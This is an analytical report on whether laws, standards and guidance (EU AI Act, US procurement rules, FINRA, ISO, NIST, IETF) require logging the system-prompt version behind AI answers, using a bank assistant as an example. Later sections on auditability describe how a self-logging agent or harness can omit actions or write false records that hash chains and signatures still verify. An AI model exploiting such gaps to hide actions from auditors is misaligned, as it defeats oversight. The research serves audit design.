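When the provider and deployer are different companies, the required records can also omit instructions the deployer adds. Suppose a software firm sells a hiring assistant, and an employer adds the instruction "prefer candidates who live within 20 kilometres". The firm's technical documentation describes the firm's design and needn't include that instruction. The employer must keep the logs the system generates, but they won't include the instruction either unless the firm designed the system to record it.

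Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths and serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident once it has established a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

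The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. If the bank's engineers ran a removal test on the live prompt, deleting a rule to see what changed, they could destroy evidence. They could avoid this by running the test on a separate copy, provided they had kept the exact version that was live at the time of the incident.

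Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

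The mortgage customer could not use this right, because the assistant that answered her is probably not high-risk and only made a recommendation. An applicant could use it if the bank turned her down after the loan assessor scored her application. The bank might tell her that the assessor gave her a low score because of her debts, and that an adviser accepted the score. Article 86 doesn't expressly entitle her to see the prompt or to know which version was active. If a rule in the prompt lowered her score, that rule was arguably a main element of the decision, but the bank would need more than a log to know that the rule had this effect.

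Articles 73 and 86 may already apply. The postponement that *Agentic process evidence* describes covers Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but these two articles are in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, they took effect on the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. A provider would then have to report and investigate serious incidents more than a year before it had to build logging into its systems. A company could reply that the two articles have little to apply to until the high-risk rules begin.

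### Whether any provision mentions the system prompt

None of these provisions mentions a system prompt, a policy version or the text that reached the model. The closest phrase in the Act is Annex IV's "version of the system", which belongs in the documentation, not the log. Any duty to record the rule set in force therefore has to come from interpreting the provisions.

The best argument that the Act requires a record of active instructions and policies starts from substantial modification. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the high-risk requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

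Suppose the bank's engineers replace version 6 of the loan assessor's prompt with version 7, which adds "treat income from self-employment as uncertain". The model, code and tools stay the same. If the new sentence makes the scores for self-employed applicants much less accurate, the system may no longer meet the Act's accuracy requirement, and the edit could be a substantial modification. Article 12 requires logging that helps to identify such situations, and a log without prompt changes would lack the most direct evidence.

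This argument has two weaknesses. First, the bank could track prompt edits in its deployment records and technical documentation, and tell an authority that the automatic log needn't repeat them. Second, the definition covers only unplanned changes, so a bank that had described monthly prompt revisions and their limits in its original assessment could say that version 7 was a planned change. It would still need the old versions to show it had stayed within the limits.

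The other half of the definition, the change of purpose, can miss changes to the system prompt. The Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions for use, promotional materials, statements and technical documentation, and doesn't list system prompts. An engineer could therefore rewrite the prompt so that the assistant did something new without changing any document that describes its purpose.

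"Traceability" can also be read more broadly, to mean that an authority should be able to find out which version of the instructions produced a given response. This seems reasonable for a system that scores loan applications, since a change in wording can change the scores. But Article 12 requires only an appropriate level of traceability, so a provider could argue that dated prompt versions are enough. They are not enough during a staged rollout, when two versions are live on the same day and the date alone doesn't identify which one produced a response.

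The Act less clearly requires providers to keep the assembled input. Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, and even there it covers only input that led to a match. The legislators evidently could have required inputs for other systems but didn't. Still, the biometric list is a minimum for one type of system, while the three purposes apply to every system the article covers. The general duty might therefore cover inputs if a provider could not monitor a system properly without them.

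| Record | Nearest basis in the Act | How far the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Article 12(3) | Express, but only for remote biometric identification |
| Version of the system | Annex IV | Express, but in the documentation |
| Change from prompt version 6 to 7 | Article 12(2), substantial modification | Strong inference if the change could affect compliance |
| Prompt version behind one response | Article 12(2), traceability | Weaker inference, depending on the system's purpose |
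| Full assembled input | Article 12(2), monitoring | Possible inference where monitoring needs it |

Compliance software can obscure these differences. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a framework that uses AI agents to find gaps in a company's compliance with the Act. The framework treats six log fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It also reports a gap when logs don't link to the system's version in a way that makes the result reproducible, citing a 2020 research paper. Most of these fields would be useful, but Article 12 doesn't list them for the loan assessor. A bank receiving such a report could easily mistake good engineering advice for a legal requirement.

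### The two logging standards

Technical standards are meant to fill in details that the Act leaves out. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write these "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but those that do can gain a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume their systems meet the requirements the standard covers. The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

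The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers what AI systems log and how, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 connects logging to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division as deliberate, with the international draft supplying the technical basis and the European draft mapping it to the law. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 among its normative references, so parts of the international text can become requirements of the European standard.

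CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) is a public preview of the international draft. It covers "common capabilities" and requirements for logging events in any AI system. A log entry can include a timestamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Three kinds of event trigger an entry: those from operation, such as a user's request or a software error; those from automated monitoring, such as a detected attack or drift in the model's behaviour; and those from human oversight.

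The provider decides which events to log based on risk, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. Possible sources include communication between the system and its components, and the system's use of stored or external data. Both would cover the bank's product sheet. The preview's lists don't mention system prompts or policies, but its definition of a log includes a system's inputs and context, which is broad enough to cover them.

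The draft's recording clause follows Article 12 closely but leaves out substantial modification. The original proposal, which appears in BSI's *AI system logging*, had already ruled defining the term out of scope. Under the proposal, the standard would also define log formats with machine-readable schemas. The draft has an information model, which describes how log data can be structured, but only as an example in an informative annex, which companies don't have to follow. Two banks could therefore both conform to the standard while storing their prompt versions differently, or perhaps not at all.

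The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, is closer to the law. It repeats the purposes in Article 12 and explains in a note that traceability there means being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or provider check that the system was operating within its intended purpose and in line with "the version placed on the market".

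This note is the best support in either preview for recording prompt versions. If version 7 is part of the product that the bank put into service, an authority can't check a response against that product without knowing whether version 7 was active. But recording the template version might satisfy the note even when a conditional section was missing from one applicant's input. The note is part of a definition in a draft, so CEN can still change it.

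The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a filter that should have checked an answer but never ran would count. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft as distinguishing changes inside the system from changes in its users or environment. An edit to a prompt would be a change inside the system, but neither the draft's examples nor VDE's summary mentions one.

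The draft could also require providers to keep logs for more than six months. The first question in its table of traceability levels is whether any harm the provider has identified would be irreversible. If so, the provider has to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it.

The free previews of the standards end before the relevant clauses, so a reader without the full texts cannot tell whether they mention system prompts, policy versions or the assembled input. The table of contents of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists a clause on "Events indicating potential substantial modifications" and a table summarising the events to log. The international draft has a clause called "Required information".

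Neither standard is finished. National bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. It was a final draft by June, and *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project page for the German version, still lists it as one. The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026 and was under approval in September. CEN expects to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first high-risk deadline.

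The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed target dates in April and August 2025, and that the Digital Omnibus cites the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed some AI drafts to skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version. If prEN 18229-1 skips the final vote, any requests for it to mention prompt versions may be held over for a second edition.

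### Whether Article 12 requires a record of human work

*Agentic process evidence* notes that keeping a log is a separate duty from human oversight, which Article 14 covers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, links the two much more closely, arguing that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are "conformance-insufficient" when people and AI systems make high-risk decisions together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible for what, or to a human check that nobody carried out properly.

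The paper proposes a minimum set of additional records. These include transfers of authority between people and the system, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to repair misunderstandings, signals of whether the participants shared an understanding of the task, and who owned the final decision. In the loan case, such a log might show that the assessor was supposed to advise, but that the adviser approved each of its scores within two seconds. A log of inputs and outputs would contain the score but not how the adviser used it.

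Article 12 is broad enough to include records like these, since "events" is a broad word and one of the article's three purposes is the deployer's monitoring. The draft ISO/IEC standard lists human oversight as a trigger for logging and gives a user's override as an example of an event. If a system's main safeguard is a human reviewer, its provider would struggle to justify a log that didn't show whether the reviewer took any action.

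However, the claim that ordinary logs fail to conform goes further than the text. The only people Article 12 requires a log to identify are those who verify biometric matches. If it already required every high-risk system to record who checked a result, this specific requirement would be largely unnecessary. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious and accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty. It bases its case for richer records mainly on Article 14, because a record that can't show whether oversight was possible is poor evidence that anyone exercised it. Article 14 is the better legal basis for most of the ICML proposal.

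The paper's two examples can illustrate why interaction records are useful, but they don't show that Article 12 requires them. One is an invented hiring process. The other is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a customer-service chatbot, a kind of system that would normally fall outside the EU's high-risk rules.

The field for declared and observed roles is the most relevant to the instructions governing a system, since the declared role is often written in the prompt. The log could show that an assistant meant to summarise job applications was in practice ranking them. The investigator would still need the version of the prompt active that day to find out whether someone had instructed the assistant to rank them.

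## What other regulators and technical bodies ask for

US rules on government purchasing mention system prompts, which the AI Act never does. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may still deliberately build a partisan judgment into a model's outputs if the user asked for it or can readily find out about it. The order allows vendors to be open about such judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt, among other documents.

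An executive order binds agencies, not companies, so these requirements apply to vendors only as terms in their contracts. Other bodies have issued supervisory guidance, voluntary standards and drafts, which have less legal force.

### System prompts in US government contracts

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued instructions for implementing the order. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), doesn't cover national security systems or a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration.

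M-26-04 sets two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, agencies must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report bad outputs. A vendor could supply all of these without disclosing its system prompt.

An agency that decides its planned use calls for the enhanced level may ask the vendor for "system-level prompts", particularly instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It may also ask which types of output the filters restrict, and what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations. If the vendor is a reseller, the agency can ask for anything the reseller added, including system prompts and filters.

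An agency could therefore obtain both the developer's instructions and the reseller's. But Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

Even full disclosure does not give the agency a record of individual responses. Suppose a housing agency buys an assistant and receives its system prompt in March. In June, an applicant complains that the assistant never told her about a grant. The agency can read the March text, but the reseller may have edited it in April, or the harness may have left out a section when it sent her request.

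M-26-04 doesn't require a log of responses and sets no retention period. It suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features. That would make the agency's copy more current, but it wouldn't show which version was active when a given response was generated.

Vendors nonetheless have a financial reason to keep a version history. M-26-04 tells agencies to identify which disclosure requirements are material to payment. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a vendor that fails to meet them could lose the contract or face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims on government money. The law firm suggests that vendors inventory their system prompts. If a vendor had disclosed version 6 of a system prompt while serving version 7, dated records would help it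 show when the prompt changed and who knew. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The Department of Energy's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, shows how one department acted on the memorandum. The letter took effect immediately and includes a clause for officers to insert into contracts.

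The clause requires the contractor to provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A good summary might satisfy that wording, but an investigator who wanted to know whether a prompt contained "do not recommend" or "do not mention" would need the prompt's text, and the clause doesn't clearly entitle the department to it.

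The contractor must also supply features that let the government "log and audit interactions", which is the closest the clause comes to requiring a record of each response. The clause doesn't define an interaction or list what the log should contain, so a log of questions and answers with no prompt version would probably comply. The letter separately requires contractors to keep audit logs as a cybersecurity measure, but doesn't specify their contents or a retention period.

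The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content-moderation settings if they are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of outputs. This list omits system prompts, although the clause's disclosure provision names them beside safety policies. A contractor could therefore argue that it may rewrite a prompt without notice as long as it doesn't change the safety policies. The department could reply that a prompt which changes the model's neutrality is in effect a safety policy, but it would be easier to add "system prompts" to the list.

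The clause is also less specific than M-26-04 about resellers. A contractor that builds on another company's model must disclose its modifications, fine-tuning or additional training. This requirement doesn't mention prompts or filters, though "modifications" may be broad enough to include them.

The clause is strict in other respects. It applies to subcontractors at every tier, and the department can withhold payment if a contractor doesn't fix a problem within a set period. It doesn't cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run facilities such as the national laboratories. The letter has no expiry date, so the clause could outlast the memorandum it implements.

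The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing schemes, has proposed its own contract clause. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and revised it on 17 June to focus on data in language models. The clause was still a proposal in July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision exempts trade secrets from its documentation duties. Many companies treat their system prompts as confidential, so a vendor might try to use that exemption to withhold its system prompt.

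### What US brokers should log and what they must keep

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises US brokerage firms under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 9 December 2025 it released its annual oversight report for 2026, which has a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA holds that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

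FINRA's new section, *GenAI*, is more specific about logs than most regulatory texts. It suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs, which may include "storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting" and "tracking which model version was used and when". For AI agents, it suggests that firms consider how to track actions and decisions, since multi-step tasks can be hard to trace.

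All of this is guidance. The passage on logs is part of a list of things that firms "may want to consider", and the section on agents is just as tentative. A firm that kept no prompt logs wouldn't break a rule for that reason alone. The section gives no retention period for the logs.

FINRA also doesn't define "prompt," which could mean the assembled input or only what the customer typed. Suppose the mortgage bank also owns a brokerage with an investment assistant, and the brokerage's staff rewrite the system prompt five times between March and June while the model stays the same. If the brokerage logs each customer's question, the answer and the model version, it has arguably done everything FINRA suggests, but its log contains no record of the rewrites.

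The binding rules are about retention. Covington points out that a chatbot's replies may count as communications that firms must keep under FINRA and SEC rules. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, six times the AI Act's minimum period. A broker that stores them electronically must either prevent later alteration or keep a time-stamped history of every change and deletion. Article 12 of the AI Act does not mention protection against tampering.

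The rule was written for letters, emails and memos, though, and it fits a system prompt badly. The assistant's answer clearly went to a customer, but the prompt went only to a model. A regulator that wanted to see the prompt might do better with FINRA Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. If the assistant kept recommending unsuitable funds, the firm would have to explain how it had supervised the assistant, which would be hard without knowing what instructions the assistant had received.

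### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST draft

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it. Under one of its controls, the organisation must keep event logs at least while a system is in use, and it decides whether to keep them at other stages of the system's life. The accompanying guidance suggests recording when someone used the system, the data it worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. The organisation sets the retention period in its own policies.

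The control is less detailed than the draft ISO/IEC 24970, which is specifically about logging. A certified bank could log the date, the customer's question and any unusual answers, but not the prompt version. The certificate would show that the bank had a process for deciding what to log, but a customer would have to ask the bank what it had decided.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting related guidance on the documents that developers publish about their models and datasets. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), numbered NIST AI 300-1, is the first public draft, published in July. NIST calls the project a "zero draft" because it intends to give the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards. The guidance is voluntary, and words such as "shall" apply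 only to those who want to claim conformity with it.

The draft recommends a version identifier and release date for any model that outsiders can use. It also has an optional field for a cryptographic signature, so that, for example, a bank running a downloaded model on its own computers could check that its copy is the documented one. The document itself must also have a version number, because a developer may correct the description without changing the model.

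None of this applies to the mortgage assistant's instructions. The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes a filter that checks the output, and it leaves documenting whole AI systems to future work. The bank could replace version 6 of its prompt with version 7, and every field in the model's documentation would still be correct.

NIST says it left out whole systems because documentation practices for them are less mature and it has found no principled way to include some components while excluding others. The second reason has some force. A system prompt can change a model's answers, but so can a filter or a collection of retrieved documents, and a template that covered all of them would soon describe the entire system. Still, an organisation can publish a version number for its system prompt without resolving that problem. CADE's *The Center for Democracy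 & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems when it commented on an earlier outline. In the July draft, NIST kept systems out of scope but invited reviewers to propose a workable boundary.

### The IETF drafts on AI agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet, and several of its participants are working on how AI agents should prove who they are and what they may do. Kasselman (2026) wrote the July text of one proposal, *AI-Auth*, with co-authors from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. A working group has adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, known as AIMS, according to the IETF's page for *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*.

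IETF documents use the capitalised words MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Kasselman writes that organisations MUST be able to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and permissions afterwards, and that audit records MUST be tamper-evident. But Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a MUST in an Internet-Draft creates no legal duty.

The draft has a minimum list of seven items for each audit event. Applied to the bank's check on mortgage applications, which blocks interest-only loans that no adviser has approved, the record might look like this:

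| Minimum item | Entry for the blocked application |
|---|---|
| The agent's verified identifier | Mortgage assistant |
| Who the agent acted for | The customer |
| Tool or resource | Mortgage application tool |
| Action requested and decision | Start application: refused |
| Time and request identifier | 10:14, request R-204 |
| Any risk assessment behind the decision | None |
| Any withdrawal of permission, and its cause | None |

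This record shows that the check refused the application, but not which version of the lending policy the check applied, because the policy version isn't one of the seven items. The policy decision record that Sure proposes, described earlier, includes the version.

Elsewhere, the draft says that an organisation MAY write its policy in any suitable machine-readable format, provided that the policy is "versioned, reviewable" and works consistently across components. Versioning is a condition of that option, so this isn't a general duty to version policies.

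"Policy" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only how agents identify themselves, what they have permission to do and how the organisation monitors them. The sentence in version 7 about interest-only loans is none of these. If the assistant answered a question without calling a tool or using a permission, the draft's minimum might not require an entry. The answer of 3 March could be such a case.

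Under the draft, how long an organisation keeps audit records depends on its own security policy. A bank that deleted its records after 30 days could conform if its policy set that limit.

A separate IETF draft on the architecture of audit records is meant to link what someone intended, whom they delegated it to, what permission the agent had and what it did. On a mailing list, Sweeney (2026) quotes a May 2026 message in which two participants suggested a session on auditing AI agents and supplied a charter for a possible working group. A record that linked intent to execution would be much closer to what the mortgage investigator needs, but it would have to include separate entries for the customer's intent and the bank's instructions.

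### The Singapore Consensus on auditability

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including people from AI companies, universities and government institutes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. The third is auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

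The companion report makes the company that builds the agent responsible for designing logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes. The company should also log reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The organisation that uses the agent is responsible for monitoring the log and protecting it from tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

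"Inputs" is broad enough to include the assembled input, and a company that read the word literally would record version 7 with every request. But the principle doesn't name system prompts or policy versions, so another company could log only the customer's messages. A log can't fully satisfy the item on retrieved information, because the harness can record that the model received the March product sheet but not whether the sheet influenced the answer.

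This principle would also help users. The companion report recommends that they be able to inspect what an agent did on their behalf, and cites an OpenAI proposal for a ledger of the agent's actions. The mortgage customer could have opened such a ledger in June and seen that the assistant had looked up current rates, but she wouldn't have learned about the interest-only rule unless the bank had added its instructions to the ledger.

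Bengio and colleagues also claim that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. The government texts they quote support only part of this. The OECD's AI principles call for records that allow inquiry into a system's outcomes. A framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee calls for operational logs of system and user activity. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic recording. None of the quoted passages mentions tampering, which companies and researchers raise in their own proposals. There is much more agreement on keeping logs than on what they should contain.

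### The texts side by side

| Source | Legal force | Names instructions or policy versions? | Applies per response? | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Binding on US agencies | Yes, system prompts, as one way to disclose | No | None |
| Vought, M-26-04 | Binding on US agencies; reaches vendors as contract terms | Yes, system prompts, at the enhanced level | No | None |
| Department of Energy clause | Contract term | Yes, a description on request | Partly: the government must be able to log interactions | None stated |
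| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Binding law for brokers | No | Yes, where a reply counts as a communication | Three years |
| FINRA report | Supervisory guidance | Model version only | Yes, as a suggestion | None stated for these logs |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Binding law, from December 2027 at the earliest | No | Events, not necessarily each response | Six months, under Articles 19 and 26 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Not in the public preview | Events that the provider selects | Not in the public preview |
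| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | No | Events that the organisation selects | Set by the organisation |
| Amironesei and Dunietz, NIST AI 300-1 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Model version only | No | None |
| Kasselman, IETF draft | Draft of a voluntary standard | Versioned permission policies, as a condition of an option | Permission decisions, not answers | Set by the organisation |
| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus | Expert recommendation | No | Yes, for an agent's actions and outputs | None stated |

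The texts that mention system prompts call for a document or a description of one. Those that call for logs list events, outputs, permissions or model versions, but not the version of the instructions behind each answer. Only the AI Act and the SEC rule set fixed retention periods, and neither mentions instructions. A brokerage that sold an assistant to a federal agency and also used it with its own customers could satisfy M-26-04 with a copy of the assistant's prompt and Rule 17a-4 with three years of answers. It could tell which prompt had produced which answer only if it had also chosen to log the prompt version.

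## Whether the record itself can be trusted

Suppose the bank did log the prompt version. In June it shows the customer the entry for response R-118, which reads "system prompt version 7", and the hash chain verifies. Her lawyer can still object that the bank's own software wrote that entry. Some researchers have approached this objection by proving limits on what anyone can conclude from certain records. Others have tested how often records are wrong and whether readers notice.

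### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao starts from the claims that organisations make about AI agents, such as "a person approves every external email". By Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable when someone has specified four things before reading any records:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed to check it, which an auditor must be able to get from named writers;
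4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our assistant is safe" fails this test. So does the bank's statement that its assistant "operates under a policy of not recommending interest-only loans", because it doesn't specify a version, period or records. An auditable replacement might be "every answer that the website assistant gave in March had prompt version 7 in its input", together with a list of the logs needed to check it and who keeps them.

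Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope complies with a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. When the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the records establish it only if the log that should contain the approval is complete for that period. The claim is *supported* if the records show that every action in scope complied, and there is evidence that they captured all of those actions. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

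The idea of an undecidable policy comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework that Zhao helped to write. It lists five questions that an audit of an agent's action has to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also proves that if checking a policy requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. The bank could log a million answers with the question, the model and the temperature, but without a field for the prompt version, an auditor couldn't tell whether version 7 was active for any of them.

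Nian and colleagues grade the trustworthiness of evidence on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. A level 1 log is append-only, a level 2 log has a hash chain, and a level 3 log also has digital signatures, so outsiders can verify it without relying on the system that produced it. Level 3 needn't be slow. Nian and colleagues cite a program that checks an agent's tool calls and writes signed, chained records, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to reply.

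### The external-email case

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy P-7, version 3, the agent may email an attachment to an outside address only under a grant, which is a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The firm claims that every such email in March 2026 met the policy.

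Three separate systems keep records: the agent logs its own actions, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery.

| What the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | March claim undecidable | A configuration contains no record of what the agent sent |
| Email tx-19, for which all three logs agree on recipient and attachment | This email complied | Three parties recorded matching facts separately |
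| Email tx-23, which a user confirmed in the chat window, but for which the server's complete log has no grant | March claim contradicted | Under P-7, a click in the agent's own interface is not a grant |
| Email tx-31, for which the agent's entry names no grant and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | The grant may have existed |
| Four emails in the gateway's log but only three in the agent's signed log | Undecidable for the extra email | People share the agent's account, so one of them may have sent it |

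The email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every March delivery to a grant, because tx-19 supports it only in its own case. The verdict on tx-23 doesn't show that the user meant to withhold permission, since the logs don't record what the user understood or intended. Zhao warns against reporting tx-31 as a breach, because a grant may have existed even though the surviving records don't contain one. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

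The bank's position resembles the first row if it has only a deployment log.

### Integrity and completeness

In the last row of the table, the agent's log has a hash chain and valid signatures, yet one email may be missing from it. Zhao proves that this weakness is general.

In the proof's model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action but never records one it didn't take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter their records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it would leave. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

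The same-records lemma concerns two worlds that leave the same records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. In both, a sound rule must return "undecidable". The proof is short:

1. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim is true.
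4. Only "undecidable" is left.

Suppose the log for the bank's assistant contains 10,000 answers from March, all generated with version 7. The log would be identical if an engineer had briefly switched back to version 6 and the harness had failed to log one additional answer that a customer received during the switch. Nobody can therefore confirm from the log alone that every answer used version 7.

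Signing the log doesn't reveal an answer that was never entered, because the signatures and hash chain verify whether or not an answer was left out. Depositing a fingerprint of the log with an outsider doesn't help either, because the fingerprint would also be the same. Zhao's corollary is that no protection of the entries a party submits can justify a finding of "supported" when that party could have left out a violation and no independent record would show it. Auditors of company accounts make the same distinction between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (every event was recorded). To test for completeness, they trace outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the books.

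The model assumes that the audited party never invents entries, which is favorable to that party. Allowing invented entries would add more possible worlds, so the impossibility results would still hold. These results give only necessary conditions. A second log doesn't guarantee support, since an action might bypass both logs.

Designers of tamper-evident logs accept this limit. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder that periodically publishes a fingerprint of its log on a public blockchain, so two companies in a dispute needn't agree on a trusted third party. In their tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering of existing entries, with no false alarms. But they state that completeness is not a goal, and that once an attacker controls the machine, the system can't guarantee that new entries are true.

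### Two claims about instructions

Zhao works out what evidence would settle six common claims, two of which concern instructions directly.

To check that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor needs records of actual runs that identify the model, the tool descriptions and each control (such as an approval step), and these identifiers must match the versions in force. A document describing the model isn't enough, because it may leave out the system's controls, as NIST's draft templates do. Zhao's list doesn't name the system prompt separately, but the bank would need it there too.

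To check the claim "the agent follows policy P", the auditor needs the text and version of the policy in force, and then applies it to the records of actions and approvals. Zhao considers this method unable to check semantic rules, which concern what a text means, such as a rule that an agent "discloses no identifying information". A program can compare an email's logged recipient with a list, but no log field can show whether the email identifies someone, because that depends on its meaning and on what the recipient already knows.

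The bank's interest-only rule is semantic too. A complete, signed log would establish what the assistant wrote and that version 7 was in its input, but not whether the answer amounted to a recommendation.

### What an outside log revealed

The email case is constructed, and Zhao has not tested the method on real records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in *Hearsay* by having five coding harnesses carry out fourteen programming tasks, using models from three companies. They kept their own ledger, outside the harness, of every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed.

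They also had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, requiring them to cite files and line numbers. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. A model from another company also found no framework with an independently checkable record. Human annotators rechecked a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this property.

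Next, they added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain verified in all 28, as expected, because the entries were already false when they were written.

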